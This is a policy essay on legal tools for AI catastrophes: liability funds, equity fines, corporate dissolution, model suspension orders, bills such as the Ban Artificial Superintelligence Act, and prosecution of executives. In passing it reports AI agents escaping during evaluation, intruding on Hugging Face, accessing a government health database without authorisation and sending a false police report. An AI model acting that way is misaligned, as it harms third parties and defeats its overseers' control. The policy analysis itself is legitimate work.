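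Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, which developers tend to underfund because their rivals can use the results. Under a method called quadratic financing, the government adds more money when several developers support the same project. The project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. The government adds nothing if one developer gives $4 million, but if four developers give $1 million each, it adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million.

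At $10 billion a year, the fees would take 1,000 years to cover a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, which is about two years of US government revenue. Most of the money would therefore have to come from taxes or borrowing. Trout notes that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe.

### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other frontier developers pay whatever the developer at fault could not. Friedman bases this on the guaranty associations through which American insurers cover a failed insurer's policies. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated by a formula from factors such as its computing power and AI revenue.

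Suppose the industry consists of five developers, each worth $500 billion. If one caused a $10 trillion pandemic, the other four would owe the remaining $9.5 trillion, which would bankrupt them all. Each would have as much to lose from a rival's pandemic as from its own. The precaution that was worth $250 million a year to one developer would be worth $1.25 billion to the industry. That is only a quarter of its value to society, but the shared liability gives rivals a reason to inspect one another, share safety research and agree on common standards. Friedman suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law.

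A developer might take more risks if its rivals will pay for the harm. Friedman's main answer is to charge rivals only after the developer at fault has lost everything. That developer would lose as much as it does now, so its incentive to be careful would be no weaker. Friedman also considers charging rivals earlier, to avoid destroying a company that is close to a major safety breakthrough. That exception would be dangerous because most developers could claim to be close to one.

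A careful developer could also go bankrupt because of a rival it couldn't control. Friedman expects developers to pressure one another, but they would need access to one another's secrets to do it well. They also couldn't easily supervise foreign competitors, who might not have to contribute. Friedman acknowledges that the proposal won't work if courts rarely hold developers liable.

### Fines paid in shares

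Coffee, who described the deterrence trap in 1981, proposed equity fines, in which companies pay very large fines in newly issued shares that go to a fund for crime victims. An equity fine can draw on a company's expected future profits, which make up much of a developer's value, without taking the cash the company needs to operate.

The state's stake equals the fine divided by the company's value after the disaster. For a $100 billion fine, the calculation is:

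| Value of the company after the disaster | Stake needed |
|---|---|
| $500 billion | 20% |
| $200 billion | 50% |
| $100 billion or less | The whole company |

An equity fine makes existing shareholders, including managers who own shares, bear the loss, and the company keeps its money for safety work and wages. It would also suit a breach that harmed nobody, especially if the developer was losing money. The $10 billion fine for skipping the precaution would take 2 percent of the example developer's shares.

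The fund would then depend on the company's success, as PG&E's wildfire victims did when half of their trust's money was in PG&E shares. A state that held half of an AI developer might also hesitate to restrict a profitable model. Selling the shares quickly would remove that conflict, but the price would probably be low just after a disaster.

### Where the money runs out

The table assumes that courts value the harm in full and that each of the five developers is worth $500 billion. The percentages show how much of the harm each tool could cover.

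| Tool | Threshold event | Large disaster | Pandemic-scale event | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100% | 100%, if investors stayed | 5% at most | What the developer owns |
| Near-miss punitive damages | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, if the developer could pay | Charge for the risk beforehand, but pay no victims unless the state saves the money | What the developer can pay per near miss, or what courts allow |
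| Trout's minimum insurance | 100% | 2% | 0.02% | $2 billion |
| A fund the size of Price-Anderson's | 100% | 16% | 0.16% | About $16 billion |
| The most that private insurers would cover | 100% | 20% | 0.2% | About $20 billion |
| State insurance | 100% | 100% | 100%, mostly from taxpayers | What the state can tax and borrow |
| Shared residual liability | 100% | 100% | 25% at most | What all five developers own |
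| Equity fine | 100% | 100%, if the company was still worth $100 billion | 5% at most | The company's value after the disaster |

A legislature could combine several of these tools. After a pandemic-scale event that caused $10 trillion of harm, private insurers might pay $20 billion, the developer at fault $500 billion and its four rivals $2 trillion. Taxpayers or the victims would bear the remaining $7.48 trillion, about three-quarters of the total. Their share would probably be higher, because if investors thought another model could cause the same disaster, the value of all five developers would fall at once, leaving them less to pay with.

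## Dissolving a company

Judicial dissolution ends a company. Without it, a developer that has paid all its money to victims and the state may still have the model that caused the disaster and the people who built it, and new investors could fund it to start operating again.

### How a court ends a company

An American company exists because a state gave it a charter, and the state can revoke that charter. OpenAI and Anthropic are both chartered in Delaware. Section 284 of Delaware's corporation law lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery, which handles business disputes, to revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. Private parties can urge the attorney general to act but can't bring a case under the section themselves.

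Section 1801 of California's Corporations Code gives that state's attorney general a similar power over companies with California charters. The grounds include serious violations of the laws that regulate corporations and fraudulent abuse of corporate powers. If the company could correct the problem, the attorney general must first give it written notice and 30 days to start correcting it. The judge may choose a milder order than dissolution. California could not use this section against a Delaware company such as OpenAI.

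A contested case would go roughly like this:

1. The attorney general files a complaint, and the company defends itself in court.
2. If the judge finds that the grounds exist, the judge revokes the charter and usually appoints a receiver, who takes control from the managers.
3. The receiver closes or sells the business and turns its assets into cash.
4. The receiver pays the company's debts, including damages that victims have won. Shareholders get whatever is left.

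When a solvent company is dissolved, its shareholders keep whatever is left after its debts are paid, unless a court also imposes a fine. If the company can't pay its debts, the case will probably end up in bankruptcy, where secured lenders are paid first from the assets pledged to them. In a federal bankruptcy liquidation, ordinary damages are paid before punitive damages and fines that don't compensate anyone.

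People can sue a dissolved Delaware corporation for three years after it dissolves, or longer if the court allows it. Three years may be too short for an AI catastrophe whose cause takes years to prove. DuPont's largest settlement over the chemical C8 came 33 years after its managers knew of the danger. If a court had dissolved DuPont early in that period, many C8 victims could have collected only from money already set aside.

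### A power that states rarely use

*The Case for a Federal Corporate Charter Revocation Penalty* (Noonan, 2012) reports that officials in all 50 states can seek to revoke a company's charter for abuse, but virtually never do. H2O's open legal casebook *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) explains that courts reserve the remedy for severe and continual crimes. Its modern example is Backpage, a classified advertising website that repeatedly carried ads for prostitution and child exploitation. In November 2018, a Delaware judge cancelled the legal existence of the companies behind it. They were limited liability companies, so the judge used a parallel statute instead of section 284. Federal agents had seized the website that April, so the companies had already lost their business when the judge issued the order.

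The older cases in H2O show how much the standard for revoking a charter varies. Illinois revoked the charter of a medical school in 1899 for selling degrees to anyone with $25, without finding that the school had committed a crime. A trial court in Tennessee revoked a Nashville baseball club's charter for playing on Sundays, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1912 because the offence was too minor.

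This tradition could fit an AI catastrophe badly, because one careless release might kill 5,000 people without being part of any continual crime. Even if it had killed nobody, a developer that hid repeated escapes by its AI agents and lied to investigators would be much easier to dissolve.

Noonan blames the rarity of these cases on states' incentives. A company's misconduct mostly hurts people elsewhere, while the state that chartered it collects the fees. Delaware was earning more than $750 million a year from corporate licences in 2010. If a company feared its home state, it could also move its charter to a friendlier one. Nobody seems to have expected Maryland, which chartered BP's American subsidiary, to act after the Texas City explosion.

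### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) introduced a bill that would make dissolution a penalty for AI companies. They had cited the Hugging Face intrusion in their announcement earlier that month, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or in most domains, or that could plan and cause humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Developers would also have to pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, until a new Department of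 Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

Under the bill, a company that violated the ban or the pause, or tried to get around them, would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The news site MeriTalk explains the corporate penalty as forced dissolution, cancellation of the charter and a permanent end to business. According to Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, judicial dissolution is the maximum sanction for a company in the bill as introduced, which suggests that a judge could impose something less.

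Under the bill, judges could dissolve a company for forbidden development even if its system had hurt nobody, while a developer whose permitted model helped to start a pandemic would not face dissolution. Like a fine for a breach, this penalty lets the state act before a disaster and without estimating the harm. But judges would need to reserve dissolution for the worst violations, so that a company that had already breached the pause still had a reason not to build a superintelligence.

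The main dispute is over how much the ban covers. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading developers already have. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

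Schlangen's reading is hard to avoid. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If "possess" has its ordinary meaning, every frontier developer might have to delete or alter its best models to escape the penalty. Prosecutors would then have to either dissolve much of the industry or leave the statute unenforced.

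Several employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who researches safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that people shouldn't gamble on it. A Google DeepMind software engineer, Swante Scholz, backed the bill in a personal capacity. Opponents of sweeping restrictions argue that China would keep developing AI while the United States slowed down. Sanders replies that the two countries could reach an agreement, as Reagan and Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons.

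Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and it had not passed by early December 2026. It will lapse if both chambers don't pass it before that Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thinks it might win some Republican votes.

### Repeat offenders and new charters

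Legal scholars have mostly proposed dissolution for companies that repeatedly break the law. Noonan would let federal courts revoke state charters after repeated convictions for serious, socially damaging crimes. This would take the decision away from states that earn money from the companies they charter. The proposed law would also protect employees during the closure and stop guilty officers and directors from re-forming the company.

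*The Science Fiction of Corporate Liability* (Ramirez, 2005) proposes a "three strikes" rule under which a trustee would separate criminal managers from the company's assets, so that shareholders and employees wouldn't suffer the losses of dissolution. This remedy is sensible when the managers are the problem, but if the danger lies in a model, new managers inherit it. Protecting shareholders from losses also gives them less reason to choose careful managers.

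Both rules depend on earlier convictions, so neither would apply to a developer whose first serious offence was a catastrophe. They would also miss some companies that look like repeat offenders. Boeing broke its agreement with prosecutors and still avoided a conviction. BP's offences in Texas and Alaska involved different subsidiaries, and if a rule counted each subsidiary's offences separately, none might ever have a third strike. A legislature would have to count offences across the whole corporate group.

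*Reconstituting Corporate Power & Accountability*, by Braman, Gabaldon and Cho (2025), avoids part of this problem because a single deferred prosecution agreement would trigger its remedy. After a conviction or such an agreement, a state would require the company to do all its future business there through a public benefit corporation, on terms the state wrote. This would apply even if the company was chartered elsewhere. Braman, Gabaldon and Cho rely on state criminal law because they think Congress and the federal courts are less able to override it than other state regulation.

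Rechartering an AI developer as a public benefit corporation would change little by itself, since OpenAI and Anthropic already have that legal form. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the company's public purpose, so the victims of a disaster could not. In an unlisted company, shareholders need at least 2 percent of the shares to sue, which would be $10 billion worth for the example developer. Rechartering would therefore be useful only if the state wrote specific duties into the new charter, such as outside approval of each release, and gave a public official the power to enforce them.

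### Arthur Andersen

The best-known corporate death in American law, that of Arthur Andersen, happened without a dissolution order. The firm was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Andersen's staff shredded large numbers of Enron documents as regulators began to investigate. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June.

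Andersen's fine was only $500,000. Clients had started to leave before the trial, because a company gains little from an audit that investors don't trust. The firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August, since federal rules did not let a convicted firm continue. In 2005, when the firm had almost no business left, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

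If a court dissolves a company by mistake, it can't reassemble the company once the staff and customers have gone, whereas it can refund a mistaken fine with interest. That is a good reason to let a company finish its appeals before a receiver sells any of its assets, though a judge may need to suspend dangerous work in the meantime.

Andersen's collapse is a poor guide to what normally happens after a conviction. The lawyer Gabriel Markoff examined publicly traded companies convicted from 2001 to 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Auditors depend on their reputation for honesty and need permission to practise, so Andersen was probably much more vulnerable to a conviction than a frontier developer would be.

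Many of Andersen's partners moved to rival firms, sometimes taking whole offices and their clients with them. This reduced the harm to employees, but it also meant that they continued their work after the firm ended. That was tolerable because most of them had nothing to do with Enron. If AI researchers moved to a rival in the same way after a catastrophe, they might take the dangerous methods with them.

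### Purdue Pharma

Purdue Pharma made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. An affiliate, Purdue Frederick, pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors and patients about how addictive the drug was, and Purdue itself pleaded guilty to three federal felonies in 2020. Under a rule that counted convictions separately for each legal entity, Purdue would have had a clean record before its 2020 plea.

Purdue entered bankruptcy in 2019 with far more claims against it than it could pay. In the 2020 plea deal, prosecutors set a criminal fine of $3.5 billion and a forfeiture of $2 billion. They agreed to accept $225 million towards the forfeiture if Purdue became a company run for public benefit, so that most of its value could go to addressing the opioid crisis.

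Purdue's owners, members of the Sackler family, had already moved much of the company's money out of reach. They took about $11 billion from it between 2008 and 2016, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024). The first bankruptcy plan would have protected them from lawsuits in exchange for up to $6 billion. The Court rejected the plan 5–4 because bankruptcy law did not allow the judge to release the Sacklers from those lawsuits without the consent of the people suing them.

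In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a new plan worth about $7.4 billion, most of it from the Sacklers over 15 years. People who don't agree to release the family from claims can still sue them. The plan replaces Purdue with Knoa Pharma, a new company owned by a foundation. Knoa would continue to make opioid medicines, as well as treatments for addiction and overdose. The Sacklers lose control and may not sell opioids in the United States.

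Converting Purdue kept the business earning money and its legitimate patients supplied, which liquidation might not have done. But it took more than six years to get from the bankruptcy filing to an approved plan. People also knew how to make OxyContin safer to sell, mainly by ending the deceptive marketing. A foundation that took over a frontier AI developer might own a model that nobody knew how to make safe, and it would need revenue from that model to pay the victims.

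### What shareholders lose

Limited liability sets the same maximum penalty for dissolution as for a fine. Suppose the example developer's business is worth $500 billion as a whole, but a receiver who sold the computers, patents and other assets separately would raise only $150 billion. The table ignores any fall in value caused by the disaster.

| Event and response | Victims receive | Shareholders keep | The business |
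|---|---|---|---|
| Large disaster, damages only | $100 billion | $400 billion | Continues |
| Large disaster, damages and dissolution | $100 billion | $50 billion | Ends |
| Large disaster, damages and a fine of everything left | $100 billion | Nothing | Continues under new owners |
| Pandemic-scale event, sale of the whole business | $500 billion | Nothing | Continues under new owners |
| Pandemic-scale event, dissolution | $150 billion | Nothing | Ends |

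After the large disaster, dissolution costs the shareholders $350 billion more than damages alone, but nobody receives that money. A fine could take more from them and give it to the state. After the pandemic-scale event, the shareholders lose everything with or without dissolution, and closing the business costs the victims $350 billion. A receiver could avoid that loss by selling the developer as a working business, but then the buyer would continue the work that the court wanted to stop.

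Dissolution may add some deterrence for managers. A founder who believes the company will change history might accept a ruinous fine if the same team could carry on under new owners, but losing the company would be worse. Dissolution is also the clearest condemnation a court can give a company, and it prevents the company from repeating the offence. Neither benefit depends on estimating the harm in dollars.

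### What happens to the model and the people

A developer's most valuable asset may be the weights of the model that caused the disaster. Selling them would raise money for victims, but unlike the machines and buildings sold in most liquidations, the weights could be dangerous in a buyer's hands. Deleting them immediately would destroy evidence that victims might need to prove what the model had contributed. The safest approach would probably be to keep one sealed copy under court control until the lawsuits ended and destroy the others, including backups and copies held by cloud companies. No court order could recover weights that the public had already downloaded.

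Computers are easier to deal with, because most of the chips could run any developer's models. The developer may rent many of them, and the cloud company can then lease those to someone else. Dissolving the company would not reduce the computing power available for dangerous work unless the court or a regulator restricted who could use the chips next.

The staff would be free to join rivals, and would take much of their knowledge about training the model with them. Some would have to stay for a while, because a receiver with no AI expertise could not secure the weights, search the chat logs or watch for misuse. The court would probably have to let the receiver pay them well to stay.

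Customers would also need time to switch to another model. A company that used the model to draft emails could switch quickly, but a hospital would have to test a replacement before using it to care for patients. The receiver might keep an older, safer model running for six months. At the example developer's normal rate of sales, that would bring in up to $25 billion before costs, and some of that money could go to victims. If even the older model was unsafe, the court would have to cut customers off despite the disruption.

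Dissolving a company would not stop its founders from registering a new one in another state the next day, rehiring the old team, and raising money from the same investors. Section 284 ends only the corporation, so a useful order would also have to bind the people who ran it and anyone who bought the model's weights. Noonan's proposal to bar guilty officers and directors from rebuilding the company is essential, but it would not cover most of the engineers, who may have done nothing wrong.

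Dissolving an AI company would hurt many people who had no say in the offence. Sought-after researchers would find work within weeks, but office and support staff might not, and small businesses built around the developer's products could fail. Very large fines can also lead to job losses, so this objection applies to them too. A court should therefore close a whole company only if most of its work is dangerous, because closing the rest protects nobody when only one model or team is at fault.

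### Whether a state would go through with it

Governments have held back from much smaller steps than dissolving a company. In 2005 prosecutors found that the accounting firm KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters. Andersen's collapse had left only four large accounting firms, and the prosecutors deferred prosecution in return for $456 million. In 2012 the bank HSBC avoided prosecution for failing to stop money laundering and paid $1.9 billion. Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, told senators the next year that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges could damage the economy.

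Frontier AI has even fewer firms than large-scale banking, and each closure would make the next one harder. Governments are also customers of these firms. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. A president who saw AI as a race with China would be very reluctant to let a court close a leading American developer, whatever it had done.

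Managers would take this into account. Suppose the state catches half of the developers that skip the precaution discussed earlier, but dissolves only 2 percent of those it catches. If nobody has been hurt, dissolution costs the example developer's shareholders $350 billion, because they keep the $150 billion that the receiver raises. A 1 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $3.5 billion. The state could deter the developer equally well, without closing it, by always fining those it caught $7 billion. If managers thought the state would never dissolve their company, the threat would not deter them at all.

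A legislature could make the threat of dissolution more believable by reducing the disruption it would cause. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest banks in the United States have had to file plans for how they would be wound down in an orderly way if they failed. A similar rule could require each frontier developer to say in advance who would hold its model weights, which staff would stay to secure them and how its customers would switch to another supplier. A judge who had such a plan would have less reason to fear the consequences of ordering dissolution.

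## Restricting a company and prosecuting its officers

Dissolving a developer ends all of its work, even if only one model is dangerous. Regulators and judges can also act more narrowly by taking a model out of use, placing an outside monitor in the company, breaking up the business or prosecuting the people in charge. They can take several of these steps before anyone gets hurt, which matters most when the harm would be too large to pay for.

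### Safety rules or lawsuits

The state can control a dangerous activity by letting victims sue after an accident or by setting safety rules in advance. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

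A frontier AI developer knows its own model better than officials do, and it will use that knowledge to prevent accidents if it expects to pay for them. The difference in knowledge therefore mostly favours lawsuits, though officials may still know things the developer doesn't, such as which terrorist groups are trying to obtain a virus.

The example developer could easily pay for the harm from the threshold event but not from the pandemic-scale event, so ability to pay favours lawsuits for the first and rules for the second. The chance that a developer escapes a lawsuit favours rules, because victims of an epidemic might never trace it to a model, and even a victim that knows who harmed it may still not sue. Hugging Face didn't sue OpenAI after the July 2026 intrusion, but worked with it to repair the damage. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) presents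 this as a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

Lawsuits usually cost less than inspections, because courts act only after something goes wrong, while inspectors must be paid every year. But there are few frontier developers to inspect. If a regulator spent $100 million a year on each of five developers, the $500 million total would be a twentieth of the yearly expected harm from a single developer with a 0.1 percent chance of causing the pandemic-scale event.

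*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) combines the chance of escaping a lawsuit with the judgment-proof problem described earlier. A company that faces only lawsuits acts as if the harm were

q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is what the company owns. If q is 50 percent, the example developer treats the large disaster as a $50 billion loss, which is half the true harm. It treats the pandemic-scale event as a $250 billion loss, which is one-fortieth of the true harm.

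Regulators in this model have a different weakness, which is that they can't tell companies apart, so they set one standard to suit the average company. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones spend too little. Shavell concludes that rules and lawsuits usually work best together, because the rules set a minimum and the fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies above it. But if the threat of lawsuits is weak enough, it adds nothing, and the minimum must be as strict as it would be without them. This is probably true of the pandemic-scale event. With so few frontier developers, though, a regulator could examine each one and set it a separate standard.

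### Taking a model out of use

An order to stop running a model prevents further harm from it even if the developer has little money, except where people have already downloaded copies. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to similar effect. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

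Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order. It said the government's letter gave no details of the danger, but that officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique exposed only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. A senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

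The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

An 18-day suspension of a model that brings in half the example developer's revenue would cost the company about $1.2 billion in sales, or four-fifths of the maximum European fine. A suspension is therefore a substantial penalty even if officials intend it only as a precaution.

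### Emergency orders and New York's abandoned ban

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill discussed earlier, would create a formal procedure for suspending a model. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes these steps:

1. If a government-licensed verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order for up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
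3. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
4. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can challenge the result in a federal court in Washington.

Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, so a developer would have less reason to complain, as Anthropic did, that it didn't know what the danger was. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still try to avoid these limits by claiming other grounds for an order, such as export control.

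The orders could stop a pandemic-scale event, but the bill would also allow them for risks that barely meet its definition of a catastrophe. A 45-day suspension of a model that brings in half the example developer's revenue would cost about $3.1 billion in sales, three times the harm from the threshold event. The same suspension would be worth that cost if it removed a 1-in-3,200 chance of the pandemic-scale event. These sums leave out the developer's savings on computing and its customers' losses. The bill allows partial restrictions, so for smaller risks the Secretary could block only the dangerous uses.

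The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion. One of them, Representative Erin Houchin, cited an AI system's escape that week as an example of what companies should have to disclose (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In August, another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Like the Sanders–Casar bill, the bill will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

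New York's legislature tried a permanent ban instead. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban, which was similar to one in California's vetoed SB 1047. Gluck describes New York's ban as strict liability, but "unreasonable" makes it closer to negligence, because a court would have had to decide how much risk was acceptable.

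The ban would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion because the ban applied only to deployment. The act defined deployment to exclude training and evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating its agents when they escaped. The FRONTIER Act's orders could cover such a test because they extend to development and internal use.

Without either measure, a developer may have no specific duty to act on a danger it finds. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that California's SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk, even one it has identified in a model already in use. The developer's own safety framework may not require it either.

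### Licences, deletion and monitors

If AI developers needed a licence to operate, a regulator could suspend it after a serious breach. In March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. No accident had occurred, but the reactors stayed off for at least two years while the company changed its management and retrained staff.

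American frontier developers don't need a licence, although the Sanders–Casar bill would require them to hold a similar charter. Licensing differs from an emergency order mainly in who bears the burden of proof. A strict licensing system would require the developer to show that a model was safe before switching it on, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the government to justify keeping it switched off. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, the burden of proof could decide whether it is allowed to run.

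A deletion order destroys a model instead of suspending it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has used such orders against companies that misused personal data:

- In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos.
- In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had illegally collected from children.
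- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete models built with shoppers' images, and not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

Everalbum paid no fine, so deletion was the main penalty. These cases concerned how a company obtained or used data, not whether a model could kill people. The FTC could perhaps extend the remedy to a developer that lied about its safeguards. It can also act against a practice likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. A developer would argue that its model's benefits outweigh the injury.

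An order to delete a model would delay a frontier developer more than stop it. The company would still have its staff, computers and training data, and could train a similar model within months unless the order also forbade that. As in a dissolution, a judge would need to keep a sealed copy of the model for any lawsuits.

A monitor is an outsider who watches a company for several years and reports on whether it keeps its promises. Judges can require one as a condition of probation, and prosecutors can require one in return for dropping charges, as they did with HSBC in 2012. A monitor makes violations harder to hide but doesn't guarantee safety. PG&E had a monitor when its power line started the Camp Fire. Prosecutors can also drop the requirement under pressure. Boeing's rejected 2024 plea deal included a monitor, but the 2025 agreement that replaced it required only a compliance consultant.

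An AI developer's monitor would need staff who understand safety tests. It would also need the right to take concerns to a judge before a release, rather than waiting for an annual report, because a developer can train and release a dangerous model in less time than many monitors take to write their first reports.

### Capping or splitting a company

Bank regulators can also stop a company from growing. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The cap lasted until 2025. A similar order could limit the computing power a developer uses for training until it fixes its safety failures. The developer could keep serving customers with its existing models, so the order would cost it much less than a suspension. No American AI regulator has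 this power, but a developer could agree to a cap in a settlement.

Splitting a company is more drastic and much slower. American courts can order a break-up under antitrust law, but only to restore competition. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025. Another judge declined that year to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reports that many observers saw a fundamental mismatch between the pace of such cases and the pace of technological change. A developer could release many new models in the five years the Meta case took.

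A split could also increase the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a court divides the example developer into two rival labs, each worth $250 billion. If each has the original company's 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing the pandemic-scale event, the total expected harm doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion a year. Each lab also has less to lose, so the precaution that halves this risk, which was worth $250 million a year to the original company, is worth only $125 million a year to each successor. If the precaution cost $200 million a year, the original company would buy it but neither successor would.

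The two labs would also race each other. In a mathematical model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, extra competitors can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

Splitting a company has some advantages, but they seem too uncertain to justify creating another frontier developer. A government might be more willing to close one of ten small labs than one of five large ones, and a lab with less political influence may find it harder to weaken safety laws.

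Separating different kinds of business would be safer. If a court made a developer sell its data centres, the new owner could refuse to rent them to a reckless lab. But it would still want the lab's money, so a regulator would have to require safety checks. Selling off a dangerous research unit would achieve less, because the danger would pass to the buyer with the staff.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

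On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The nonprofits are suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which California's attorney general is also using against OpenAI. They allege that five practices are unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

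Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that one AI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and that another sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. It also cites a filing that Anthropic made two days earlier for its planned sale of shares to the public, in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

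That admission supports the case for acting before harm occurs, but the nonprofits face serious obstacles. Private groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that the staff time an organisation spends countering an unlawful practice can count as such a loss, which may help them. They must also persuade a state judge to halt a whole industry's research when Congress has not done so.

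Even a complete victory would bind only the companies in the case. Startups and foreign developers could continue, and might hire the researchers whose work had stopped. A narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking agents outside a secure environment, would be easier to justify and enforce. The case could also discourage executives from warning the public about their technology, because those who had never done so would be harder to sue.

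### Prosecuting executives

Prison can deter someone whose company cannot pay a large enough fine, and shareholders can't serve the sentence for them. Prosecutors normally have to show that an executive took part in a crime, which is difficult in a large company. American law makes an exception for some public health offences, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Under *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), senior officers can be guilty of these offences without committing or even knowing about them, if they had the authority to prevent them. Slabe notes that officers have a defence if they were powerless to prevent the violation.

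John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse, and Park was convicted and fined only $250. Prosecutors didn't have to show that anyone had fallen ill. Later penalties under the responsible corporate officer doctrine have sometimes been heavier. Three Purdue executives who pleaded guilty in 2007 paid $34.5 million between them but avoided prison. Two executives of an Iowa egg company were each sentenced to three months in prison after its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010.

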